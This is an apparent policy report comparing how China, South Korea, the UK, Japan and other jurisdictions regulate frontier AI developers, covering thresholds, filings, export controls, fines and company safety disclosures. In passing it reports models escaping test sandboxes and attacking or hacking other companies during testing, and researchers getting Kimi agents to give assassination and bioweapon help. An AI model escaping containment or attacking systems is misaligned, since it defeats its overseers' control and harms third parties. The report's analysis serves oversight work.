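Colville, an analyst at the think tank ASPI, adds that the benchmarks for malicious AI cover escaping from sandboxes (isolated test environments) and self-replication. Western safety researchers treat these abilities as warning signs that people could lose control of a model. The draft would forbid a Chinese company to export the technology, but not to build it or use it inside China. The company would have nothing to report under the draft until it wanted to export the technology.

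The restricted entries include tools that find software vulnerabilities, planning and tool-using agents that exceed set performance levels, some designs for AI chips and memory chips, and methods for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips. They also include voiceprint recognition and translation between Chinese and minority languages.

The draft restricts the "core technology" of frontier models, which means the weights, important checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods for making training and inference more efficient. The restriction covers a model if it took at least 10^26 FLOP to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or has reached a "global leading" level of capability (draft quoted in ChinaTalk, 2026).

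As Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain, the draft's compute, parameter and capability tests are alternatives, so a model with 2 trillion parameters would need an export licence whatever its training data. Training on "important data" is a separate entry with its own exceptions. Important data is a category below core data, and covers information whose leak may endanger national security, the economy or public safety. One exception applies when important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the total and the company meets further conditions, such as preventing the model from reproducing the data. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) instead describes controls on models that were trained on important data and also have 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking, but the draft's wording doesn't support this.

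The parameter test currently matters most. According to ChinaTalk, the research group Epoch AI estimated that as of October 20 no released Chinese model had reached 10^26 FLOP and that the largest runs used about 2 × 10^25. But four Chinese models had more than 2 trillion parameters, among them Moonshot's Kimi K3 and an Alibaba model named Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. The name indicates 2.4 trillion parameters in total and 95 billion active on each token. If Alibaba trained it on 40 trillion tokens, as in the earlier example, the rule C ≈ 6 × N × D gives 6 × 9.5 × 10^10 × 4 × 10^13, or about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. That is well below 10^26, so a control based on compute alone would not cover the model. To reach 10^26 with so few active parameters, the company would need about 175 trillion tokens.

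Developers can avoid the parameter test by building a model with slightly fewer than 2 trillion parameters, and the ranking test seems meant to catch such cases. It covers models in the global top ten for overall performance, specialised abilities, number of calls, safety, training efficiency or other qualities. Read literally, the test might require a licence for a model because it is one of the ten safest in the world. The draft does not name a ranking body, so a company may not know whether its model is in the top ten.

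The consultation closed on November 15. China does not appear to have issued a final list since then, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal on December 3.

### Open weights, interfaces and servers abroad

The Ministry of Commerce doesn't regard every way of giving foreigners access to an AI model as an export. In answers to reporters reproduced in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), a spokesperson said the decisive question was whether restricted technology moved from China to another country. Under the proposal, a restricted model would be treated as follows:

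| How the model reaches foreign users | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| API, website or app | Not a technology export |
| Lightweight version on the user's device | Not a technology export |
| The developer's own cloud abroad | Export, with an automatic licence available |
| Weights delivered to a foreign customer | Export that needs a licence |
| New open-source release | Export, with an automatic licence available |
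| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

Companies have a reason to publish large models before the list becomes final, because new releases will then need a licence but weights that are already public won't. ChinaTalk points to this incentive and mentions DeepInfer, software that makes models run more efficiently, which DeepSeek published four days after the announcement.

How much freedom open-source developers keep will depend on what "automatic licence" means. The ministry's phrase suggests that a company could export as soon as it reports. Colville notes that China has never used automatic licences for technology, and that those for imported goods usually take about ten working days. Colville thinks the ministries want to monitor releases more than obstruct them, because open-source AI is central to the leadership's strategy. The system would still let them delay or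 block a release later. If the purpose is monitoring, it could become China's closest equivalent to advance notice of a frontier release, although the notice would go to the commerce ministry rather than the CAC, which handles the safety filings.

### What exporters already have to register

The registration duty took effect on October 16 and lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force. A company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or lets a foreign entity become its owner or controller. The ministry can add other cases. The duty also covers exports that had begun but were not complete on October 16. Companies must decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

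According to etnet's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026), a company reports its identity, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected value. The form also has a field for exports without a contract, which ChinaTalk suggests may refer to open-source releases and to code shared within a corporate group. None of the listed cases explicitly mentions open-source releases, and Akin regards the scope of the reporting duty as unsettled.

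In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese AI-agent start-up that had moved to Singapore. Chinese authorities reviewed the deal and had it reversed. ChinaTalk argues that under the new approach, a similar sale would need an export licence even if the company moved its headquarters abroad first.

Registration gives Beijing a record of technology that leaves the country, but not of training. If a company registers a model under the frontier entry, the ministry learns that the company believes the model meets at least one of the three tests, but not when the company trained it or how it behaved in safety tests. A company that served only foreign customers through an API on Chinese servers would apparently fall outside both systems, because the CAC's filing covers services for the public in mainland China and the ministry doesn't treat API access as an export. Chinese rules on cybersecurity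 and cross-border data would still apply.

### The six tests applied to China

Measured by the six questions from the comparison of American laws, China has binding rules on four, but the rules have a different purpose.

| Test | China, December 2026 | Reach on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | No legal duty | Only in the advisory Framework 2.0 |
| Notice to government | Filing before public launch; registration before export of listed technology | Little in the filing; some in the export entries |
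| Incident reports | Illegal content and serious cybersecurity incidents | Only if the event is also a cybersecurity incident |
| Outside testing or audit | Officials test the service before launch | Mainly content |
| Whistleblower protection | A public right to complain, but no AI-specific protection for employees | None |
| Penalty | No launch, suspension of the service, or fines under other laws | Depends on a breach of the duties above |

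China requires faster incident reporting than any American state. Under national rules in force since November 2025, most network operators must report a serious cybersecurity incident within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure within one. The rules would probably apply if a Chinese model broke out of a test and attacked other companies, as OpenAI and Anthropic reported their models had done, and caused enough damage. They would not apply if a lab discovered in testing that its model gave expert help with a biological weapon. California's definition of a critical safety incident doesn't clearly cover such a discovery either, but a large developer there would have to address it in its published risk assessment.

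The highest fine under China's Cybersecurity Law is about as large as California's maximum for a single violation, and neither would be a serious expense for Alibaba. But a company that can't get a filing number loses access to the whole Chinese consumer market.

### Why the information stays in Beijing

The interim measures require everyone who takes part in a security assessment or inspection to keep state secrets, trade secrets and personal information confidential. The CAC's public list gives each service's name, company, province and filing date. A foreign government can use it to confirm that a product exists and which company is responsible for it. The list contains no test results, training compute or refusal rates. The export registrations go to a separate system run by the commerce ministry.

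China isn't alone in this secrecy, but the EU's AI Act does require a public list of models with systemic risk. China's list doesn't distinguish Kimi K3 from a hospital's appointment assistant. KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026) reports that Beijing and Washington have discussed notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Those notices would cover emergencies, not the routine contents of a filing.

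Outsiders learn more from the models themselves. When Moonshot publishes weights, anyone can test what the model can do, without help from the CAC. The export controls could reduce this source of information if the ministry used its licences to hold back releases. They might also complicate European supervision. The AI Office can demand technical documentation that includes a model's architecture, which the Chinese draft lists as core technology that needs a licence. It is unclear whether a Chinese company would need Beijing's permission to answer such a request.

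### How strict is China compared with the United States?

China arguably controls its AI companies more tightly than the United States does. Its rules apply nationwide and before launch, to companies of any size, whatever compute they used. Officials test the product and can refuse to approve it. California doesn't require developers to get state approval for their precautions. American officials can also hold up a model, as they showed with Anthropic in June, but they had to improvise with export controls, while the CAC does it routinely.

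Little of this control concerns catastrophic risk. The compulsory tests deal with speech, and the documents that deal with weapons and runaway AI are optional. China has no equivalent of California's regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and its main AI rules exempt that use. California's law requires developers to show their government more about how they would prevent a mass-casualty event than China's rules do.

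The two views are compatible, and they disagree over how easily China could redirect the controls it has. Hogue-Spears's argument that the release gate already exists is strong but incomplete. The CAC could add tests for biological or cyber capabilities to the filing standard without a new law, and companies would have to take them seriously. It would need testers with quite different expertise from the people who check answers about Chinese history. Tests in the filing would also miss the release of open-weight models, because the filing covers services, while the release of weights would go through the commerce ministry. If the ministry grants licences as soon as companies report, nobody will have time to test the weights for dangerous capabilities before people abroad download them.

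## What do South Korea, the United Kingdom, Japan and other countries require?

South Korea has a binding law on the most capable AI systems, while the United Kingdom and Japan rely mostly on developers' cooperation. The Korean law uses the same threshold as California, 10^26 FLOP, but adds two conditions, and its maximum fine is only about $20,000. When it took effect in January 2026, the government said no model in the world met the conditions.

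### South Korea's three conditions

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on January 22, 2026. More than 80% of its provisions promote the industry, Kim Kyeong-man, who heads AI policy at the Ministry of Science and ICT, told reporters, according to ZDNet Korea's *정부 "AI기본법, 위험 대비 제도일 뿐…과도 규제 아냐"*. The rest cover the labelling of AI-generated content, "high-impact" AI in fields such as energy, medicine and hiring, and the safety of very large AI systems. Only the rules for very large systems are aimed at frontier models.

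The safety duty is in Article 32, which leaves the threshold to a presidential decree. Park (2026), in *Challenges in Korea's AI Framework Act*, lists the decree's three conditions, and a system must meet all of them:

- its training took at least 10^26 FLOP in total;
- it uses state-of-the-art AI technology;
- its risks could have broad and significant effects on human life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

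The duty isn't limited to general-purpose models, so a very large system for a single purpose, such as designing proteins, could also qualify.

The threshold is high by Korean standards. The ten thousand chips in the earlier example would need about 290 days to reach it. Two English-language guides, one by Eichen for a privacy professionals' association and the other Lee's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), make it sound far higher by giving it as 10^26 operations per second. That unit measures a computer's speed rather than training compute, and reaching that speed would take 100 billion of the same chips.

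South Korea's two extra conditions are important because a developer above 10^26 FLOP can still say that its technology is no longer state-of-the-art or that its risks are not broad enough. Both conditions are matters of judgment, with no numerical threshold. In the EU, by contrast, a model above 10^25 FLOP falls under the special duties unless the developer can show that it poses no systemic risk.

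### Has the ministry found any model that qualifies?

No AI system yet appears to meet South Korea's standard. Kim said in January that none did, at home or abroad, and described the duty as a precaution against more powerful systems to come. The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports the same view. The ministry had taken this position since at least September 2025, when it published the draft decree, though Asia Business Daily reported at the time that the ministry expected models above the threshold to appear.

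This is hard to reconcile with outside estimates of training compute. Park cites Epoch AI's estimates of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10^26 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, both released in 2025. Park calls such estimates speculative, and the ministry may have been unwilling to rely on them. It may also have thought that these models failed one of the other two conditions. It is unclear from the briefing which explanation is correct, although SBS's *AI 기본법 시행 앞두고…정부 "규제보다 진흥"* describes the assessment as weighing compute together with a model's design goals and level of risk.

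The government's position looks weaker now than it did in January. The same three conditions still applied in September, when *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니* (윤현성, 2026) compared them with American proposals to slow AI development. By then OpenAI had disclosed that its models had hacked another company during testing. It would be hard to argue that models like these use outdated technology or pose no broad risk, so the remaining question would be how much compute they took. The Korean ministry can ask OpenAI for that figure, but outsiders can only estimate it.

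If the ministry started to apply Article 32, it would probably affect American companies first. According to Park, no Korean model reaches 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimated in October that the largest known Chinese training runs used about a fifth of that. So the duty currently doesn't cover LG, Naver and SK Telecom, or the Chinese labs whose models Koreans can download. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover some of the Chinese models.

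### What a developer would have to do

Under Article 32, a company with a qualifying system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety accidents, and submit the results of this work to the science minister.

The details are in ministry guidelines, which Eichen describes as interpretive rather than legally binding. South Korea's AI Safety Institute was responsible for drafting the safety guidelines, according to Park. In Eichen's summary, the developer looks for risks through research, past incidents and red-teaming (adversarial testing), and updates its assessment every quarter. The people who assess the risks must be independent of the development, business and marketing teams, though they can work for the same company. After reducing a risk, they assess it again to check that the measure worked.

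The developer must submit the results within three months of determining whether its system meets the criteria, and must send an update within one month if it discovers new risks or makes a change that increases them. Article 32 does not require the company to wait for the ministry's answer before launching. A company could therefore release a model, spend some time deciding whether it qualifies, and send the ministry its first documents months later.

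Incident reports are due much sooner in South Korea than in California. The guidelines give a developer 24 hours after it becomes aware of a safety incident to notify the ministry, seven days to report on its initial response and 15 days to report how it resolved the matter. California normally allows 15 days for the first report. The Korean definition of an incident is also broader. It includes loss of control, major malfunctions, harmful or illegal outputs and the accidental exposure of personal information, if the effects are significant. A large chatbot company that took this definition literally could send reports quite often, and the ministry would have to pick out the serious ones.

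These duties fall on the company that trained the system, not on businesses that build services with it. A business becomes subject to them if it substantially changes the system, for example by retraining a third or more of its parameters or changing its architecture. Someone who makes large changes to a qualifying open-weight model could therefore become responsible for it in Korea, even if the original developer never dealt with the ministry.

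Like most of the laws discussed so far, the Act appears to leave a gap for models that a company keeps for itself. It defines a developer as someone who develops AI *and provides it*, so a lab that trained a system above the threshold and used it only for its own research might have nothing to submit. The Act also exempts AI for national defence and security. The presidential AI committee said in November 2026 that the government would pursue separate legislation for those uses, according to 세계일보's *정부, AI 입법 기준 통일…초지능·사이버보안 등 7개 TF 가동*.

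Park traces part of the frontier provision to SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Korea didn't require outside audits of frontier developers. An industry group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI had urged the ministry not to make external certification or verification compulsory. Park writes that the Korean government weighed the American companies' views carefully because of its alliance with the United States, possible trade disputes and Korea's wish to keep access to the companies' technology.

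### Foreign companies and their representatives

The Act applies to AI from abroad if it affects users or the market in Korea. A foreign company with no address or office in the country must also appoint a domestic representative if it meets any one of four tests. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, an American government guide for exporters, gives them as:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year;
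- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year;
- an average of at least one million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the year;
- a past fine for failing to obey an order from the ministry.

Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026) reported in January that OpenAI and Google met the criteria. The first test is based on the whole company's revenue, so a large foreign company may need a representative even if it has few Korean customers. A small lab that publishes weights may not need one, because downloads bring in no revenue and people who run the model on their own machines aren't counted among its users.

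The representative submits the safety results for very large systems and helps the company comply with the rules on high-impact AI, according to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026). Like the EU's authorised representatives, the representative gives officials someone to contact but does not give them access to the model.

### Inspections, fines and the grace period

The ministry can request data, carry out inspections and order a company to correct a violation. According to the law firm Cooley, the ministry can also suspend a service that threatens safety. On paper, these powers compare well with the AI Office's powers over models, which don't include a right to enter premises.

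The fines are much weaker, with a maximum of 30 million won. A company can be fined for failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a representative, refusing an inspection or disobeying an order. Cooley's list of violations doesn't include a breach of the frontier safety duty itself. If a developer submitted nothing, the ministry would have to find out and issue a corrective order, and could impose a fine only if the developer ignored that order.

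Lee argues that Korea's maximum fine means little to most medium-sized and large companies, and contrasts it with the EU's maximum of €35 million. The EU maximum applies to prohibited practices, but even the €15 million in the EU's limit for model developers is more than 800 times the Korean maximum. The power to suspend a service is a more serious threat, at least for a company with many paying users in Korea.

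For now, the ministry is using few of these powers. It announced a grace period of at least a year, during which it investigates only exceptional cases, such as those involving loss of life or human rights violations, and generally defers fines. Lawyers disagree about whether the grace period also covers corrective orders. Shin & Kim says it does, while Eichen writes that the ministry can still issue them. The period can end in January 2027 at the earliest, and officials have said they might extend it depending on international standards and the market. Lee would prefer the government to phase in enforcement and raise the fines.

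Companies have been more concerned with other parts of the Act. The ministry's help desk had received 461 online enquiries by late September, according to *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조벼리, 2026). Of these, 212 were about transparency, mainly how to label AI-generated content, and 117 were about whether a product counts as high-impact AI. This makes sense if no company believes it has a system that meets the frontier conditions. But the ministry has therefore spent the Act's first year mostly on watermarks and product categories, and has had little practice with the documents that a frontier developer would submit.

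South Korea's AI Basic Act may change before anyone tests it. 안세준 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counts nine amendment bills between June 22 and August 3. One would let the state designate and manage high-risk models that could endanger national security or public safety. This power would be closer to the European Commission's, which can designate a model regardless of compute, and it could cover Chinese models below 10^26 FLOP. Another bill would require companies to set limits in advance on what their AI agents may do.

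South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said in September that the country was in no position to slow AI development, according to 서울신문's *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과… “한국, 속도 늦출 여유 없다”* (2026). His ministry is revising its guidelines on high-impact AI and hopes to finish in January 2027.

### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has no statute on frontier AI, even though Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. In July 2024 the government promised legislation on the developers of the most powerful models, but it has not yet introduced a bill.

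Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models with the developers' agreement. Some companies give it access before release. The institute cannot make a developer hand over a model, announce a training run or postpone a launch. If a company offers only a week of access, or a version that differs from the one it plans to sell, the institute can object but has no legal power to require longer access or the version to be sold.

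Because the institute can't fine companies, they have less reason to bring lawyers to every conversation, and they may show a tester they trust things that no law requires them to disclose. California's law doesn't give the state a right to test models. The weakness of the voluntary arrangement is that access depends on the company's goodwill, and companies have less reason to grant it the more they have to hide. A Chinese lab can also ignore the institute, which then has to work with whatever the lab has released.

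General laws still apply to AI developers in Britain. If a company trains a model on personal data, for instance, the data protection regulator can demand information and impose a fine of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That is far more than any penalty in the Korean Act, but it is for privacy violations. Data protection law does not require a developer to tell the regulator whether its model can help someone build a weapon.

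In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. Business Quarter reported in December that Prime Minister Andy Burnham had indicated that international principles should come first. He wants other governments to agree to a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. Waiting could make sense if a British law alone would add little to the EU's. But the government doesn't need an international agreement to require developers in London to report training runs or incidents. Until it passes a law, it will know only what the companies choose to share about them.

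### Japan

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it has been fully in force since September 2025. Its main purpose is to encourage AI research and use. It contains no compute threshold, no duty to register a model and no fines.

Article 7 of the law makes companies that develop or use AI in their business responsible for cooperating with government measures. Article 16 requires the government to gather information on AI at home and abroad, analyse cases in which improper use of AI has violated people's rights, and give companies guidance and advice based on its findings. The government also issues guidelines on responsible development under Article 13.

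Officials could write to a developer after an incident, ask what happened and what safeguards the model had, and recommend changes. They could also ask about training compute or safety test results, because the Act doesn't limit what they can ask about. The company is supposed to cooperate, but the Act sets no penalty for refusing.

The effect of these requests depends on the company. A Japanese firm that wants public contracts and deals with several ministries has good reasons to comply, and Japanese regulators have long relied on this kind of informal guidance. A foreign lab with no business in the country has few reasons to respond. The government can still enforce other laws, such as those on copyright and personal data, but they wouldn't help it find out about a dangerous model that hadn't yet harmed anyone.

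### Canada, India and Singapore

Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have set binding rules for high-impact AI systems, but the bill lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. India's November 2025 AI governance guidelines and Singapore's 2024 framework for generative AI advise developers on managing risks but create no new legal duties. A company that ignores them may still break a privacy or consumer protection law, but neither document requires it to report to the government on its frontier models.

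### The main jurisdictions compared

Only the EU's rules can require a company to notify the authorities before it finishes training a general-purpose model, based on the model's training compute. China requires a filing before a public launch, but long after training. In South Korea and the American states, the authorities may receive much of the information after a model is in use, and Britain and Japan set no fixed time for notification.

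| Jurisdiction | What triggers the duty | What the government receives | Before or after release | Foreign firms | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Notification, incident reports and documents on request; safety frameworks and model reports from Code signatories | Notification within two weeks of knowing the model will reach the threshold; model report normally by release | Yes, if the model is on the EU market | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
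| China | Public launch of a service that could sway opinion; export of listed technology | Self-assessment, documents and access for testing; export registration | Before public launch or export | Yes, if they serve the public in mainland China | No launch, suspension, or fines under other laws |
| South Korea | At least 10^26 FLOP, state-of-the-art technology and broad, significant risk | Results of risk management; incident reports | Within three months of determining whether the system qualifies, possibly after release | Yes; larger firms without an office need a representative | Up to 30 million won, for example for disobeying an order; possible suspension |
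| United Kingdom | No frontier statute | Whatever developers agree to show UK AISI | Sometimes before release, by agreement | Voluntary | None specific to frontier AI |
| Japan | No threshold; a general duty to cooperate | Answers to government requests | No fixed time | Apparently, if they do business in Japan | None under the AI Promotion Act |
| California, New York and Illinois | More than 10^26 FLOP, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports; registration in New York and Illinois | Summaries at regular intervals; incident reports after the event | Yes in principle, but enforcement abroad is uncertain | Up to $1 million per violation in California; up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois |

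## Which duties bind the leading companies outside the United States, and what do they disclose?

All the leading AI developers outside the United States have to follow some rules, but few have to tell anyone how they manage catastrophic risk. The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring this disclosure, but much of what companies submit to EU regulators is not made public. Cohere, Naver and G42 have published safety frameworks voluntarily. The Chinese companies that build the strongest foreign models have not, and the American state laws don't currently seem to apply to them.

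### The Seoul commitments

On May 21, 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. According to the UK government, they would not develop or deploy a model in extreme cases where they couldn't reduce its risks enough. The commitments are voluntary, so no government can fine a company for breaking them.

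Four more companies joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an American non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. Nine of the 20 signatories are headquartered outside the United States: Mistral, Cohere, Naver, Samsung, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), and the Chinese companies Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI.

Of those nine signatories, only Cohere, Naver and G42 had published a framework for severe risks by December 2025. Samsung had published one for AI on its devices, which METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists separately. Nine of the 11 American signatories had kept the promise to publish a framework.

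*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded all 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it didn't mention it and 100% if it met the highest standard. The overall score gave equal weight to how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and assigns responsibility for them.

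In SaferAI's study, G42 scored 24%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%, and Anthropic had the highest score, 34%. G42 came third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind, but SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework. Cohere came last, partly because it leaves out risks that others include. It rejects radiological and nuclear risks and self-replicating AI as categories because it considers research on them immature.

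These scores measure what a company promises in one document, so a lab would score well with a detailed framework that it ignored, and badly with a vague one despite careful testing.

### Who signed the EU's Code of Practice

Mistral and Cohere also signed the EU's Code of Practice, but no Chinese, Korean or Gulf developer did. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed all of it. Eight are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow and Writer. Besides Mistral and Cohere, the others are Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs from Germany, Almawave, Domyn and Fastweb from Italy, LINAGORA and Pleias from France, and four smaller firms, AI Studio Delta, Bria AI, Dweve and Open Hippo. The list has changed since August 2025, when Kroet (2025) reported 26 initial signatories.

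xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had taken no public position when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) checked.

### What each company has disclosed

The EU AI Act applies to any company below that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. The table lists the home-country rules and voluntary steps for each company. "None known" means the company is not on METR's list of published frameworks.

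| Company | AI rules at home | Seoul commitments | EU Code | Framework for severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Chinese filing and export rules | No | No | None |
| Moonshot | Same | No | No | None known |
| Alibaba | Same | No | No | None |
| Z.ai | Same | Yes | No | Promised, not published |
| Tencent | Same | No | No | None known |
| ByteDance | Same | No | No | None known |
| Mistral | EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | Promised, not published |
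| Cohere | No Canadian frontier statute | Yes | Yes | Published |
| Naver | Korean AI Basic Act | Yes | No | Published |
| LG | Same | No | No | None known |
| SK Telecom | Same | No | No | None known |
| G42 | No known UAE frontier statute | Yes | No | Published |
| TII | Same | Yes | No | Promised, not published |

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments organised by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. But Chinese companies publish few safety test results. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* describes a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. The models came from nine companies, including all six in the table. The researchers could match a published safety result to only 31 of the models,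 and for nine of those the result was available by launch.

The 3.6% figure may be somewhat unfair, because a company can release many small variants that nobody would expect to help build a weapon. More worryingly, SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public test results covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. The companies may have run such tests privately.

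The companies describe their precautions in quite general terms. According to Mint, DeepSeek says it conducts safety assessments and red-teaming throughout development, and advises people to restrict what AI agents may do without approval. Alibaba has a set of principles, and Tencent has a safety framework for data, algorithms and operations. As Mint describes them, none of these measures specifies how dangerous a model would have to be for the company to hold it back. Moonshot began a review in September after researchers got its Kimi agents to explain how to carry out assassinations and make biological weapons.

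Z.ai has been more open than the other Chinese companies, though it still hasn't published the framework it promised in Seoul. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, the company carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems, according to Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson. But the American testing body CAISI found that, for the earlier GLM-5.2, Z.ai had reported no results of its own on the security of AI agents.

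Some companies have published their training compute or enough information to estimate it. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model (2024) gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP at the usual six FLOP per active parameter per token. LG's report on EXAONE 3.5 (2024) gives 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP for its largest version. Both figures are well below the EU threshold, but the models are now old.

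Mistral signed both voluntary agreements but has published no framework. If one of its models poses systemic risk under the AI Act, the Code requires Mistral to give the AI Office a framework and a model report. European officials could therefore hold documents that the public has not seen. The Future of Life Institute found no public commitment by Mistral to notify governments of serious incidents, and no public incident reports. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Mistral had not completed the G7's voluntary questionnaire on AI safety, whose answers the OECD publishes.

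The EU's rules matter more for Cohere than Canada's, since Canada has no law on frontier models. Naver, LG and SK Telecom don't have to submit risk reports to their ministry for now, because their models are below the Korean threshold. G42 and TII appear to face the fewest duties, though TII's open-weight models can bring it under the EU's rules, subject to the exception for open-source releases.

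### Could California or New York regulate a Chinese developer?

California's SB 53 has no exemption for foreign companies. In the text archived by AGORA, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or started a training run intended to use that many. The definition doesn't mention where the developer or its computers are. "Deploying" a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification or copying, which would include publishing the weights.

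The $500 million threshold includes affiliates' revenue, and the law doesn't limit it to revenue earned in America, so sales from Alibaba's online shops and Tencent's games would count. DeepSeek might exceed the threshold if its founder controls both it and High-Flyer, the hedge fund it grew out of, because High-Flyer's revenue could then be included. A developer below the threshold would still have to report critical safety incidents, publish basic information about each new frontier model, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

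New York's law applies only if there is a link to the state, and a Chinese model running on a server in Buffalo would seem to have one. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a company that only hosts or uses someone else's model is not a frontier developer, so the duties would fall on the Chinese lab.

New York lawmakers originally defined large developers by compute in the RAISE Act, but switched to revenue when they amended it, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. This change favours labs that release their model weights for free, because free downloads add nothing to revenue, however many people use the model.

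All the Chinese developers probably fall below the compute threshold for now, judging by Epoch AI's October estimate of their largest training runs. That estimate came shortly before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro and Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max. Anyone can count Kimi's parameters, but Alibaba has not released Qwen4-Max's weights, so outsiders have less evidence for estimating its training compute.

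### Where enforcement would fail

If Moonshot trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and published the weights without reporting anything to California, the state's attorney general would first have to prove how much compute Moonshot used. The weights alone wouldn't show this, and Californian officials can't inspect a data centre in China.

The attorney general would also need a court with jurisdiction over Moonshot. American courts generally want evidence that a foreign company deliberately did business in the state. Selling API access to Californian customers would help show this, while posting a file online for anyone to download would be weaker evidence.

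Even if California won, it would need to collect the fine from assets in the United States, because courts in one country generally don't enforce another government's penalties. It could find some belonging to Alibaba, which has shares listed in New York and runs a cloud business in America, but SB 53's fines are too small to matter to the company. A smaller lab without American assets could ignore the judgment.

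New York would have the same problem if the lab ignored the state's registration rule. Neither New York nor the European Commission could recall copies that people had already downloaded.

### How independent reviewers grade the companies

The most recent broad comparison is the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, which covers nine companies. Seven outside experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators in six areas and gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew. The institute averaged the grades on the American scale, from zero for an F to 4.0 for an A. Evidence collection ended on June 3.

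The table gives the four companies outside the United States, with the highest- and lowest-graded American companies for comparison.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D | D |
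| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* swaps the ranks of two of the Chinese companies. The index puts Z.ai fifth and DeepSeek eighth.

The grades for safety frameworks call for some caution. Z.ai and Alibaba got a D- although neither has published a framework, and the institute says their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. DeepSeek is under the same regulation but got an F. Mistral also got an F, although it has to follow an EU law that deals with severe risks much more directly than the Chinese rules do. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers cannot check how the reviewers weighed the law against a company's own efforts.

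The index also rewards openness and concern about advanced AI, whose dangers the institute campaigns on. Its indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed the superintelligence statement. Z.ai answered the survey, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index didn't suit its approach of letting people download and modify its models. That complaint may be fair for some indicators, but an open-weight developer can still test a model for dangerous capabilities and publish the results.

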